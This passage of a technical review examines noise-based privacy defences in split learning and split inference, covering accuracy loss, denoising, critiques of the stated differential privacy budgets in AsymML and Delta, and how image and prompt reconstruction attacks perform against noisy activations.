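When the noise stays in the activation, the model usually loses accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) calls the trade-off between privacy and accuracy fundamental. *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals* (Xu, Maity and colleagues, 2026) reports that split learning can tolerate strong noise with almost no loss of accuracy.

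Noise lowers accuracy in two ways. It destroys information that even the best classifier would need, and it causes further errors in a network trained only on clean activations. Training on noisy activations can correct those further errors but cannot recover the lost information.

### How noise spreads through the layers

Independent noise of standard deviation σ on each of d entries has a norm of about σ√d. Clipping limits the norm of the signal to C regardless of d, so an activation with more entries contains more noise for the same amount of signal. With σ = 1, the noise has a norm of about 55 on an array the size of a CIFAR-10 image and 388 on one the size of an ImageNet image.

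Those totals overstate the damage because later layers average some of the noise away. A filter with weights w turns noise of strength σ into noise of strength σ‖w‖. If the filter averages 16 entries that have nearly the same value, the signal keeps its size and the noise falls to a quarter. A filter that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour increases the noise by a factor of √2 and leaves only the small difference between the two pixels as signal. Broad shapes can therefore survive noise that wipes out texture and faint edges.

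ReLU causes a different kind of error by shifting values upward on average. With noise, an entry whose true value is zero averages about 0.4σ after ReLU, because ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, also pushes values up. A network trained on clean data has not learned to handle these shifts, so they cause errors in its later layers. Because the shifts are predictable, a network trained with noise can learn to correct for them.

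In language models, the noise can grow from layer to layer. *HiddenEcho* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) added noise to the embeddings entering Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model with 27 of its layers on the server, and compared each layer's output with its output for clean embeddings. At η = 100, under metric differential privacy, the mean squared difference reached 14.69 at the last layer. Some of this growth may be harmless, because a transformer's activations also tend to get larger with depth and the figure is not adjusted for that. Still, the noisy model scored only 0.551 when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

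### Fine distinctions fail first

How much information the noise destroys for good depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose the activations of two equally common classes lie at two points a distance D apart. The best possible classifier then makes a mistake with probability

Φ(−D/2σ)

If cats are 8 units from lorries and 2 units from dogs, noise with σ = 1 causes confusion between a cat and a lorry 0.003% of the time and between a cat and a dog 16% of the time. Doubling σ raises these error rates to 2.3% and 31%.

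Clipping limits D to 2C. In the earlier example, where σ = 4.84 and activations have norm 1, no training method could distinguish two classes at opposite extremes with more than 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The number of classes also matters, even if they are all equally distinct. Suppose each class has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and every activation points along the direction of its class with norm 3σ. The best classifier picks the direction in which the noisy activation is largest. It is right about 90% of the time with ten classes but only about 41% with a thousand, because noise can then push any of 999 wrong classes above the right one.

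Noise lowers accuracy more on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes and many of them are similar breeds of dog. Its activations also contain more values, so the total noise is greater at a given clipping norm. But large photographs are more repetitive, so averaging removes more of that noise.

In Niu and colleagues' tests, adding noise to the whole activation fell furthest behind Delta in accuracy on ImageNet. Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but they used different networks, and their ImageNet noise was too weak to give a useful privacy guarantee.

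### Training on noisy activations

The simplest remedy is to add noise during training too, so that the later layers learn to rely on patterns that survive it. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained the server's layers on noisy examples and recovered 47 of the 55 points of accuracy lost to noise.

Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is less encouraging. Participants who added noise scored 7 points higher when all five added it than when only one did. Each participant's noise was equally strong in both cases, so the gain came from training the server on more noisy examples. But even when every training example was noisy, accuracy was still 26 points lower than without noise. The network was small, and a larger one might have recovered more.

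To help a participant who is the only one adding noise, Pham and colleagues have the server copy each batch it receives, add extra noise to the copy, and train on both versions. They report that this substantially reduced the problem.

Pham and colleagues tried adding the noise at different layers. Noise on the input blocked reconstruction best but lowered accuracy the most, and they found the best balance with noise close to where the network is split. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that splitting the network at a deeper layer gave more privacy for the same loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that each layer moves the classes further apart relative to the differences within them, so the same noise causes fewer mistakes at a deeper layer.

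Titcombe and colleagues had the easiest task, classifying digits. Their model was still about 98% accurate when trained with noise, and they suggest that an existing system could get some of this benefit by retraining only the server's layers.

Training that recovers accuracy can also weaken privacy. If training updates the device's layers and nothing limits the size of the activations, the network can learn to produce larger ones. If they become ten times as large, the noise is ten times weaker relative to them, for the attacker as well as the classifier. Clipping the activations or freezing the device's layers prevents this. If an experiment does neither, readers can infer little about privacy from σ unless they also know the signal-to-noise ratio after training.

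Diffusion models, which generate images, are a special case because they are already trained to clean up noisy inputs. In *Towards Privacy Preserving Split Learning for ControlNet*, Yao (2025) used that noise as part of the privacy protection for ControlNet, an add-on for steering an image generator with, for example, a sketch. Yao reports no loss of image quality. Classifiers don't normally train on noise, so adding it makes their task harder.

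### Training the noise instead of the network

Shredder, the 2020 system that measures leakage by mutual information, trains the noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. Mireshghallah and colleagues chose this approach because most companies' models are proprietary, and their owners would not want to change a carefully built network.

Shredder starts training with an array of random Laplace noise the same shape as the activation. It adds this array to the activations of training images, runs the server's layers, and calculates how each noise entry affects the result. It then adjusts the noise, keeping every weight fixed. Once accuracy on a separate set of images is acceptable, it saves the distribution of the noise values and the order of the entries. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated this until they had the 20 saved patterns described earlier.

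Shredder loses little accuracy, but independent Gaussian noise of the same strength might lower accuracy more. Shredder's training steers the noise towards patterns that the classifier tolerates, and the saved orders make the noise nearly a fixed offset, which the classifier tolerates much better than noise that changes completely with every image.

Mireshghallah and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the device's layers and has unlimited computing power. But the reduction in mutual information they report is an average, so it does not limit what such an attacker could learn about any one photograph.

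### Scaling and masking

Xu and colleagues reduce the error in noisy activations before training on them, using either scaling or random masking. Scaling multiplies the noisy activation by a constant c between 0 and 1. Random masking keeps a fraction p of the entries, chosen at random, and sets the rest to zero.

Both can bring the noisy activation closer to the clean one. Let s be the mean squared value of the clean entries. The table gives the mean squared error per entry, with worked values for σ = 0.7 and c = p = 0.1, example settings in Xu and colleagues' published code.

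| Treatment | Mean squared error | If s = 0.1 | If s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | σ² | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Scaling | (1 − c)²s + c²σ² | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Masking | (1 − p)s + pσ² | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Masking and scaling both move the activation towards zero, which is a better guess than the noisy value when the noise is stronger than the signal. The same settings do harm when the signal is stronger. If c equals p, scaling always gives a smaller error than masking.

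Scaling can reduce the error without giving the classifier more information, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The next layer could have achieved the same effect with smaller weights. The benefit probably comes from steadier training, because very noisy activations produce extreme scores and erratic weight updates. Masking discards information, but it resembles dropout, a common training technique that stops a network from relying too heavily on any single entry.

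Xu and colleagues prove that both treatments estimate the clean activations accurately, and report that at high noise levels, deep networks using them came close to their noise-free accuracy. Their code covers handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and two collections of written reviews.

By default, the code cuts the network at its last layer, so the data owner does almost all the computation and has very little left to outsource. By that point, a ResNet-50 has reduced a photograph from 150,528 values to 2,048, and the classes are already well separated. This makes recovering nearly all the accuracy much easier than it is after the first layer.

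Xu and colleagues also found that the denoised networks resisted a state-of-the-art attack better than networks with noise alone. If the device masks the activation before sending it, the attacker receives fewer values, which would explain the result. Scaling cannot help in that way, because an attacker who knows the constant can divide by it. If scaling does add resistance, it must be because training changes the device's layers or because the attack does not adapt to the scaling.

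### Discarding content before adding noise

*InfoDecom* is based on the observation that defences waste noise on details the classifier doesn't need. It removes those details before adding noise, so less noise is needed to meet a given privacy target.

1. The device divides the image into 8×8 blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform, and discards the strongest low frequencies. By default it keeps 54 of the 64 frequencies.
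2. The device's layers train with a penalty on the distance between the activations of different images, which makes the images harder to tell apart.
3. The device adds Gaussian noise.

Delta also treats the low frequencies as the private part of the image, but its private model still uses them, while no part of the system here uses them.

The noise level comes from a target F for a leakage measure called FSInfo, which is based on Fisher information. A lower F is stricter. The formula is

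σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) / (e^F · √(2πe))

where J is the matrix of the encoder's sensitivities and d is the number of input values. The numerator is the geometric mean of the sensitivities along J's principal directions. At the default target of F = −1, σ is about 0.66 times that mean, so an encoder that responds less to its input needs less noise.

Noise set from the geometric mean of the sensitivities can leave a direction exposed. In the earlier two-pixel example, with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1, the mean is 1 and σ is 0.66, so an attacker could read the more sensitive pixel to within about 0.07. If the encoder ignores even one direction, the mean is zero and the formula gives no noise, so the calculation has to exclude the frequencies the device has discarded.

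The paper tested each component by removing it from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with only the first convolution running on the device. The attacker trained a network to reconstruct images from noisy activations.

| Version | Accuracy | Attacker's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 73.29% | 0.0843 |
| Without discarding low frequencies | 62.73% | 0.0849 |
| Without the distance penalty | 74.53% | 0.0835 |
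| Without noise | 72.74% | 0.0826 |

Discarding low frequencies raised accuracy by more than 10 points at the same noise target and left the attacker's success about the same. But the noise itself made almost no difference to the attack, whose reconstructions were off by about 37 brightness levels out of 255 with or without it.

The amount of discarded content had a much larger effect. Keeping 41 frequencies instead of 54 raised the attacker's error to about 49 brightness levels and lowered accuracy to 69.05%. Keeping only half of them lowered accuracy to 36.45%. Tightening the noise target from −0.5 to −2 lowered accuracy by almost 5 points and raised the attacker's error by only about one level.

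*InfoDecom* reports a better balance between accuracy and reconstruction error than four other defences, including Shredder and noise set by Maeng and colleagues' Fisher information formula. But 73% is low for CIFAR-10, on which ResNet-18 reached about 93% without noise in Maeng and colleagues' tests. Results on a face dataset were also erratic, with accuracy rising from 92.98% to 96.93% when the noise target became stricter, so differences of a few points between defences may not mean much.

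### Whether an attacker can clean the signal too

If the server can learn to work with noisy activations, an attacker can too. Whether this matters depends on the basis for the privacy claim.

Later processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee or a valid limit on mutual information, so the server can recover accuracy by retraining its layers, or by scaling the activation after it arrives, without weakening either. Guarantees based on Fisher information also depend on the device's layers, and have to be recalculated if training changes those layers.

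Attacks alone give weaker evidence of protection, because an attack network trained on clean activations may fail on noisy ones for the same reason that Wang and colleagues' classifier did before they retrained it. A fair test lets the attacker train on noisy activations, as the server does, and tells the attacker about any scaling or masking.

Even then, the classifier has an advantage over an attacker, because it only has to pick one class and can combine evidence from the whole picture, while the attacker has to recover many separate details. Averaging 64 noisy entries reduces the noise to an eighth, which may be enough to recognise a patch of sky but not to read a number plate. The advantage is smaller when the data are low-rank, because an attacker who knows the data's main directions can also average over many entries.

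The advantage may also be too small to be useful. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* tested noise in a system where many devices train together, and reconstruction failed only at ε = 0.1. If that privacy budget covered replacing any photograph with any other, no training method could raise accuracy on ten classes above about 11%.

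Denoising on the user's device avoids the problem, because the device has clean data that the attacker lacks. In Li and colleagues' system, the server sends its intermediate activations back, and a small network on the device combines them with the clean embeddings. The server sends compressed activations from only the most influential layers, which reduces traffic by more than 85%. The correction lowered the last layer's error from 14.69 to 8.31 without changing the measured privacy, because the server received the same noisy embeddings as before.

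At η = 100, correction raised the score for classifying financial news from 0.596 to 0.857. But making the noise about 60 times weaker raised the corrected score only to 0.866, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the device's network using its clean embeddings. As with Delta, a fair comparison would include that small network on its own. The server clearly contributed more on BBC articles, where the same reduction in noise raised the corrected score from 0.732 to 0.951.

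## What does a stated privacy budget promise?

Comparing the accuracy of two defences makes sense only if they give the same privacy, which most papers express as a budget ε. AsymML states a budget of 1, and Delta states 1.4. Both are small enough to rule out confident guesses about a photograph. Whether they actually limit the GPU's operator that much depends on how large the data values were, how often the operator received them, and which change to the data the guarantee covers.

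### The scale of the images in AsymML

The Gaussian mechanism sets σ in proportion to the sensitivity Δ, so σ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data. In *3LegRace*, Niu and colleagues list the σ they used but not the norm of the images. The norm can be worked out from their formula.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used batches of 32 from 50,000 images, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If q is the chance that a batch contains a given image, the factor √(2 ln(1.25q/δ)) is about 2.94. The listed σ for noise on the whole image is 2.5, so the largest image must have a norm of 2.5/2.94, or about 0.85. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 0.97.

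These norms are surprisingly small. The preprint mentions only a "standard data preprocessing procedure", which usually means shifting and scaling the pixels to a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. A CIFAR-10 image then has a norm of about 55, the square root of its 3,072 values, and an ImageNet image has a norm of about 388. Scaling the pixels to the range 0 to 1 instead would not lower the sensitivity, because it depends on the image with the largest norm, and an all-white CIFAR-10 image would still have a norm of 55.

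If the pixels did have unit variance, the residual would hold at most 5% of the norm, or about 2.8. With AsymML's noise of σ = 0.12, the formula then gives ε ≈ 68 instead of 1. Even 68 is too low. The theorem is stated for any positive ε, but its proof covers only values up to 1. By Balle and Wang's lower bound on σ, ε must be at least Δ²/(2σ²) for noise this weak, which is about 266. For ImageNet, the same bound is above 15,000.

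If the images really had a norm of 0.85, the stated budget would be roughly right for a single release. But the residual would have a norm of at most 0.04, while noise of 0.12 on each of 3,072 values has a norm of 6.6. The noise would be about 150 times as large as the residual, so very little of the residual would reach the GPU.

The noise would also be about eight times as large as the whole image. The enclave adds the GPU's noisy output to its own, so the first layer in effect processes the complete image plus the noise. Only patterns with more than 2% of the image's energy would be stronger than the noise, and there can be at most 50 of those. A network is unlikely to classify photographs well from so few patterns, but Niu and colleagues report accuracy "almost the same as the original models".

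The noise therefore seems either too weak for the stated budget or too strong for the reported accuracy. Unit-variance pixels fit the accuracy results better. Noise of 0.12 would barely change such an image, while noise of 2.5 would swamp it, which fits the large drop in accuracy that Niu and colleagues found when they added noise to the whole image. This is only arithmetic on published settings, and knowing the largest image norm would settle the question. AsymML's twentyfold reduction in noise holds either way, because it depends only on the residual's share of the norm.

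### Repeated releases

A privacy budget also has to cover everything the operator receives. Under basic composition, k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. For 200 releases at ε = 1, the total ε is 200.

Another rule, advanced composition, gives a total of

ε·√(2k ln(1/δ″)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

with slack kδ + δ″, where δ″ is an extra slack that the analyst chooses. It helps when each release has a small budget. With δ″ = 10⁻⁵, 200 releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 0.7 instead of 2. At ε = 1, however, the formula gives more than 400, so basic composition is better.

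If the operator receives k copies of the same residual, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average of the copies contains all the information they provide about the residual. The noise in that average has standard deviation σ/√k, so the k releases are exactly equivalent to a single release with that much noise.

Niu and colleagues trained AsymML on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes. The first layer's residual depends only on the image, so it stays the same in every pass unless training randomly crops or flips the image. If the enclave draws fresh noise each time, averaging 200 copies reduces the noise from 0.12 to 0.0085, a factor of about 14.

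With unit-variance pixels, a typical residual entry is about 0.05. The noise in a single copy is 2.4 times as strong, but averaging the copies reduces it to a sixth of the residual's strength. The operator would then have a fairly clear view of the data the noise was supposed to hide.

With images of norm 0.85, one noisy residual has an exact ε of about 1.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 200 together have an ε of about 31. Deeper layers add to this total because each of their residuals is another release, even though the operator cannot simply average them as the weights change. If all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 leaked at the same rate, 200 passes would bring ε to about 220. AsymML's theorem covers one noisy release and does not calculate the total privacy loss over many.

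Delta avoids this problem because it makes each noisy training residual only once, so 150 passes reveal no more than one.

### What counts as neighbouring data

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell neighbouring datasets apart, so what it guarantees depends on how neighbours are defined. *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* (ICLR Blogposts) explains that in ordinary private training, the output is the trained model, and an observer should not be able to tell whether any particular record was used. Each record is partly hidden because the model depends on all the records together.

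AsymML and Delta also use neighbouring datasets, and in both theorems the neighbour has one record replaced by zeros. But the GPU receives a separate noisy residual for every image, so the other 49,999 images do not help to hide any given image. The comparison is therefore between one image's noisy residual and noise alone.

If ε is small when a photograph is compared with a blank, the guarantee protects the photograph's content as well as its presence. The noisy activations from photographs A and B each have a distribution similar to those from a blank, so their distributions must also be similar to each other. With δ = 0, the budget for exchanging A for B is at most 2ε.

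This guarantee does not cover labels or a person who appears in many records. Delta's gradients reveal the label, so if a record includes its label, no useful guarantee applies to the whole system. If the dataset contains 100 scans of one patient, removing all of them can change the residuals by ten times as much as removing one.

### Amplification by sampling

Delta's budget of 1.4 includes a reduction for random sampling, called privacy amplification. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to training with differential privacy, lists privacy amplification among the important topics that people often overlook.

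The idea is that a training step can reveal nothing about a record it did not use. Suppose each step uses a given record with probability p, and a step that does use it satisfies ε′-differential privacy with δ = 0. Compared with a dataset that lacks the record, the probability of any output is then unchanged in a share 1 − p of cases and at most e^ε′ times as high in the rest. The overall factor is at most 1 + p(e^ε′ − 1), which gives

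ε = ln(1 + p(e^ε′ − 1))

With a slack, the discount also gives δ = pδ′. Niu and colleagues use these formulas in the published version of Delta. For CIFAR-10, they used batches of 64 from 50,000 images, so p = 0.00128. Solving for the budget before the discount gives

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^1.4 − 1)/0.00128) ≈ 7.8

For ImageNet, with batches of 256 from about 1.3 million images, the same stated budget of 1.4 corresponds to ε′ ≈ 9.6. A larger dataset therefore allows weaker noise for the same stated ε, although the server receives each photograph's residual in the same way whatever the dataset's size.

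When ε′ is large, sampling lowers it by at most about ln(1/p), which is 6.7 for Delta's CIFAR-10 settings. In an earlier version of the proof, Niu and colleagues treated this reduction as proportional and multiplied σ by p. This gave a much smaller noise level of 0.007C, where C is the clipping norm. Noise that weak has an ε of at least 10,000, so subtracting 6.7 makes almost no difference.

AsymML applies the discount only to δ. For an image in the batch, its proof allows a slack of δ/q, which is about 1.6% for CIFAR-10 and 9% for ImageNet, instead of the stated 0.001%. The exact values are lower, about 0.03% and 0.3% if the images have the small norms that the formula implies, but still far above the stated slack.

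Amplification is well justified when the attacker cannot see which records a step used. Ordinary private training adds noise to the sum of a batch's gradients, and that sum does not show which records are in the batch. An outsourced GPU, by contrast, receives a separate array for every image in the batch. Random sampling affects only when the operator receives a given image's residual, and the operator has received them all by the end of the first pass through a shuffled dataset.

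Adding up the discounted budget of 1.4 per step over the roughly 781 steps in one pass through CIFAR-10 gives almost 1,100. The undiscounted budget of 7.8 is far lower and covers every pass, because Delta never redraws the noise.

### The number that fits the server

The right ε depends on what the operator is trying to find out. The table uses Delta's CIFAR-10 settings and assumes noise of 1.4C, from Delta's published formula. The exact values come from Balle and Wang's condition.

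| What the operator tries to find out | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dataset contains a photograph, from one random training step | 1.4 (stated) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Whether a residual comes from that photograph or a blank | 7.8 (Delta's formula) | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whether a residual comes from that photograph or a blank | 3.3 (exact) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Whether a residual comes from that photograph or another | up to 7.3 (exact) | 10⁻⁶ |

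The exact value for a blank is lower than 7.8 because the noise variance scales as 1/ε′ in Delta's formula and as 1/ε′² in the classical one. Delta's formula therefore adds more noise when ε′ is above 1. If Niu and colleagues did use noise of 1.4C, Delta protects a residual better than its own undiscounted budget implies.

An attacker would also guess less accurately on average than these budgets allow. With noise of 1.4C, even the best possible attacker would distinguish a photograph from a blank correctly at most 64% of the time, and one photograph from another at most 76% of the time. The budgets are higher because ε also limits how much an attacker can learn from the rare outputs that reveal much more than usual.

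For a server that eventually receives every training record, the last row is the most relevant if the operator wants to know what a photograph shows. It is also the most relevant row for inference, because a user who sends one photograph to a trained model is not part of a random sample, so p is 1 and sampling does not reduce the budget. Delta's formula would require noise of 4.6C, more than three times as strong, to give that user a budget of 1.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, even if the budget only covered telling the photograph from a blank.

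All of the exact values depend on the noise in the experiments actually being 1.4C, which the accuracy results make doubtful.

### Why a useful encoding gives something away

Some researchers doubt that any method could give a small ε for single inputs and still be useful. A noisy activation is an example of instance encoding, which turns each private input into an array that an untrusted server can work with. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Carlini and colleagues that instance encoding cannot provide both strong indistinguishability and usefulness.

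The basic conflict is easiest to see in classification.

1. Suppose a server can classify photographs accurately from their encodings alone.
2. An attacker who controls the server can run the same classifier, since it needs nothing except the encoding.
3. Give this attacker a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a lorry and the encoding of one of them. If the classifier answers "cat", the attacker guesses the cat.
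4. The guess is right about as often as the classifier is, so the attacker can tell the two photographs apart.
5. Strong indistinguishability would keep any attacker close to 50%, so the encoding cannot provide it.

Differential privacy limits how accurately a server can classify inputs from their encodings alone. Reaching 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires an ε of at least 4.6, and reaching 66% on ImageNet requires at least 7.6. Collecting more training data does not raise this limit.

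The conflict is smaller for an encoding that serves a single task, which could in principle hide everything except the class. A cat classifier, for example, has to separate cats from lorries but not one cat from another. An encoding meant for any task its owner might later choose cannot hide that much, because any two photographs have different labels in some task.

Hwang and colleagues therefore think that applying differential privacy to an encoding is not enough to call it safe. They write that "any meaningfully strong DP guarantee is incompatible with utility in instance encoding". On this view, a small published ε for a useful encoding is a reason to check what the budget covers.

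### Accepting a weaker guarantee

One response, favoured by Hwang and colleagues, is to settle for a lower bound on reconstruction error. How useful this bound is depends on what the user wants to hide. If a hospital sends an X-ray for diagnosis, a blurred reconstruction may be harmless, but the server still learns the diagnosis, which may be the most sensitive information.

Metric differential privacy instead hides small changes to the input. Hwang and colleagues object that a small distance often has no clear meaning, particularly between activations rather than images. They also point out that the method requires a limit on how much the network can amplify a change, and that calculating this limit exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Adding noise to word embeddings avoids the calculation, because the noise comes before the network's deeper layers.

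PAC privacy can allow the server to learn the class while limiting reconstruction, because the user chooses what counts as a successful attack.

### Withholding the low-rank part

AsymML and Delta can avoid the conflict in a different way, because it arises only if the server can make the prediction from what it receives. Delta's private model does not need the residual, so the combined system can be accurate even if the residual reveals almost nothing.

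However, the noise also limits how much the residual can contribute. Noise with σ = 1.4C lets through at most C²/(2σ²) nats per photograph, or about 0.36 bits, and this limit applies to the enclave's final prediction as well as to the attacker, because the enclave does not remove the noise. The limit is consistent with the noisy residual's small gain of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Withholding the low-rank part thus makes high accuracy compatible with a small ε, but mostly because the enclave does the useful computation itself.

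Slalom's masks do not have this limit, because the enclave can remove them.

### Protecting membership only

The budget can also be read as a promise about membership, as in ordinary private training. Whether a hospital's dataset includes a particular patient can be sensitive in itself, so a small ε for membership is valuable. Accuracy can remain high because the model learns from thousands of people and depends little on any one of them.

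That reasoning depends on releasing something that combines many records, such as a trained model or the sum of a batch's gradients. An enclave could release only noisy sums, but it would then have to compute each record's gradient itself, which is the work the owner wanted to outsource. When the GPU receives one residual per image, an attacker can test whether a photograph is present by examining that photograph's own residual. A promise to hide membership therefore needs as much noise as a promise to make the residual look like a blank.

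A promise about membership in the training set does not help the user during inference. The operator already knows that the user sent a photograph, and the user wants to hide what it shows.

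## Do reconstruction attacks get through the noise?

Weak noise often fails to stop reconstruction attacks, and noise strong enough to stop them has usually ruined the model's output. The disputed cases lie in between, where a defence has no useful formal guarantee and can be judged only by the attacks researchers have tried against it. Attacks have improved a great deal since 2019, and some defences that withstood early attacks have failed against later ones.

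### Three kinds of attack

The oldest approach is to search for a picture that gives the right activation. The attacker starts with a random picture, runs it through the device's layers and compares the result with the activation the server received. They then adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The reconstruction is the picture x that minimises

d(f(x), a) + λ·R(x)

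Here f stands for the device's layers, a is the observed activation, and d measures the distance between two activations. R is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty used by He and colleagues is on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures. The attacker needs the weights of the device's layers to work out how to adjust the pixels.

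An attacker can also train a decoder. They run their own pictures through the device's layers, add the same kind of noise, and train a network to turn each noisy activation back into its picture. They need pictures similar to the private ones and a way of getting the activations for them, but not the weights. The trained decoder reconstructs a photograph in a single pass. If training minimises squared error, the ideal decoder outputs the average of all the pictures that could have produced the activation, so any detail the activation leaves uncertain is blurred.

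The newest attacks search among the pictures that a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, can make. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The attacker adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like, say, a human face. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can serve the same purpose.

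### Why an image model removes noise

An attacker who can choose every pixel freely may reproduce the noise, because a speckled picture can match a noisy activation better than the true picture does. If the attacker searches only the outputs of a good generator, which can't produce that speckle, the search returns the natural picture that fits best.

To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose the activation has 65,536 entries and 512 numbers control the generator. Near any one picture, the generator can vary the activation in at most 512 directions. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all 65,536, so only about 1/128 of that energy can affect the search result. If the noise was as strong as the activation, the remaining noise is about 9% of the activation's size, a signal-to-noise ratio of 21 dB.

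The same calculation explains why very strong noise still works. In the earlier example, differential privacy required σ = 4.84 for an activation of norm 1. The noise in the generator's 512 directions would then have a norm of about 110, so the search would find a picture that fits the noise and has little to do with the original. A better generator would not help, because the guarantee covers every attack.

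Generators may be unable to produce an unusual picture, and they fill in details that the activation doesn't contain. A sharp, realistic face may belong to the wrong person, so realism is not evidence that an attack has worked.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, argued that nobody had systematically checked whether the existing defences were robust. They considered added Laplace noise, randomly deleted entries, and networks trained to resist a simulated attacker. Their own attack cleans the activation before decoding it:

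1. The attacker trains an unprotected copy of the network on their own pictures.
2. They run the same pictures through the protected and unprotected versions, and train a second network to turn each protected activation into its clean counterpart.
3. They train a decoder on the cleaned activations, while continuing to train the cleaning network.

This attack doesn't need the weights of the protected layers, but the attacker needs pictures like the victim's. Yang and colleagues report a 74.2% improvement over the baseline attack and conclude that the existing defences were inadequate. That percentage compares two attacks across several kinds of defence, so it doesn't show how recognisable the reconstructed pictures were at a given noise level. But the method would work the same way with Gaussian noise, and it casts doubt on any defence tested only against a decoder that skips the cleaning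 step.

GLASS, a 2023 attack, was the first to use a GAN against split inference. According to *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), it produced convincing images despite six earlier defences, including Titcombe and colleagues' Laplace noise and Shredder's learned noise. Shredder's saved noise patterns make reconstruction easier. An attacker who collects many noisy activations can group them by pattern, even when there are 50 patterns, and then attack each group as if only one pattern had been used.

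Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, improved on GLASS with an attack called progressive feature optimisation (PFO). The generator is a chain of blocks, in which the early blocks set the overall shape of a face and the later ones add detail. GLASS adjusts only the numbers that control the generator. PFO adjusts these first, then the values passed from each block to the next, from the first block to the last. It limits how much these values can change, because large changes produce unrealistic faces.

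The table shows results for 64×64 photographs of faces and a ResNet-18 with no defence.

| Attack | Early cut: PSNR | Early cut: SSIM | Late cut: PSNR | Late cut: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with smoothness penalty | 24.1 dB | 0.73 | 14.1 dB | 0.31 |
| Trained decoder | 25.1 dB | 0.76 | 20.8 dB | 0.64 |
| GLASS | 29.3 dB | 0.89 | 20.3 dB | 0.64 |
| PFO | 33.1 dB | 0.95 | 21.8 dB | 0.70 |

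The oldest attack would make the late cut look safe, but the other three recover much more from the same activations.

With the early cut, PFO also got through three defences that change the network instead of adding noise. It reached 31.2 dB against DISCO, which removes some channels, and 29.1 dB against the Siamese defence, which trains the network to resist inversion. NoPeek, which trains the network to make its activations depend less on the input, did better and limited the attack to 22.4 dB. Qiu and colleagues also list Laplace noise with a scale of 1.0 as a defence, but they report neither results for it nor the accuracy of the defended models. These results are therefore good evidence that attacks have improved, but not direct evidence about noise.

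Diffusion models have extended these attacks to larger networks. In DRAG, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture at each step. The attacker runs that estimate through the device's layers and uses the mismatch with the observed activation to steer the next step. Lei and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, to attack CLIP, a public vision transformer. From the output of CLIP's twelfth layer, DRAG reached an SSIM (averaged over several image scales) of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for the smoothness-penalty search and 0.24 for GLASS. The score fell to 0.40 when Lei and colleagues replaced the general image generator with one trained only on bedrooms, so much of DRAG's success comes from what the generator learned in training about how pictures look.

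Those scores come from only ten photographs in each of three collections. The defences tested were DISCO, NoPeek and shuffling the image patches, none of which adds Gaussian noise. One result still matters for any defence. When DISCO removed half the channels, DRAG's score was 0.08. But the removed channels had unusually small values, so an attacker could find them and leave them out of the comparison. Leaving them out was enough on its own to raise the score to 0.46.

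### Recovering prompts from noisy activations

The most direct recent test of Gaussian noise is on language models. *What Does the Server See?* introduces ActInv, an attack on a system in which the user's device runs the first five blocks of a model and sends the result to a server. The server knows the weights of those blocks.

Words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so ActInv works on the tokens' embeddings. It starts with random embeddings, runs them through the five blocks, and adjusts them together for 2,000 rounds until the result matches the observed activation. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this took about seven minutes per prompt with one consumer graphics card.

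The table shows the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B, on general questions. GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 4.

| Noise variance | Qwen3: tokens correct | Qwen3: answer quality | Falcon3: tokens correct | Falcon3: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 3.14 | 95.8% | 2.45 |
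| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

Noise with a variance of 0.1 made Qwen3's answers noticeably worse but left the prompt almost fully readable. In one example, the attacker got only one word wrong, "seared" for "scared", in a question about why people enjoy being scared by horror films. With a variance of 1, the reconstruction was gibberish, but so was the model's answer, which discussed whether an investment would be profitable. The defence worked even less well for Falcon3, whose answers became almost worthless while most of the reconstructed tokens were still correct.

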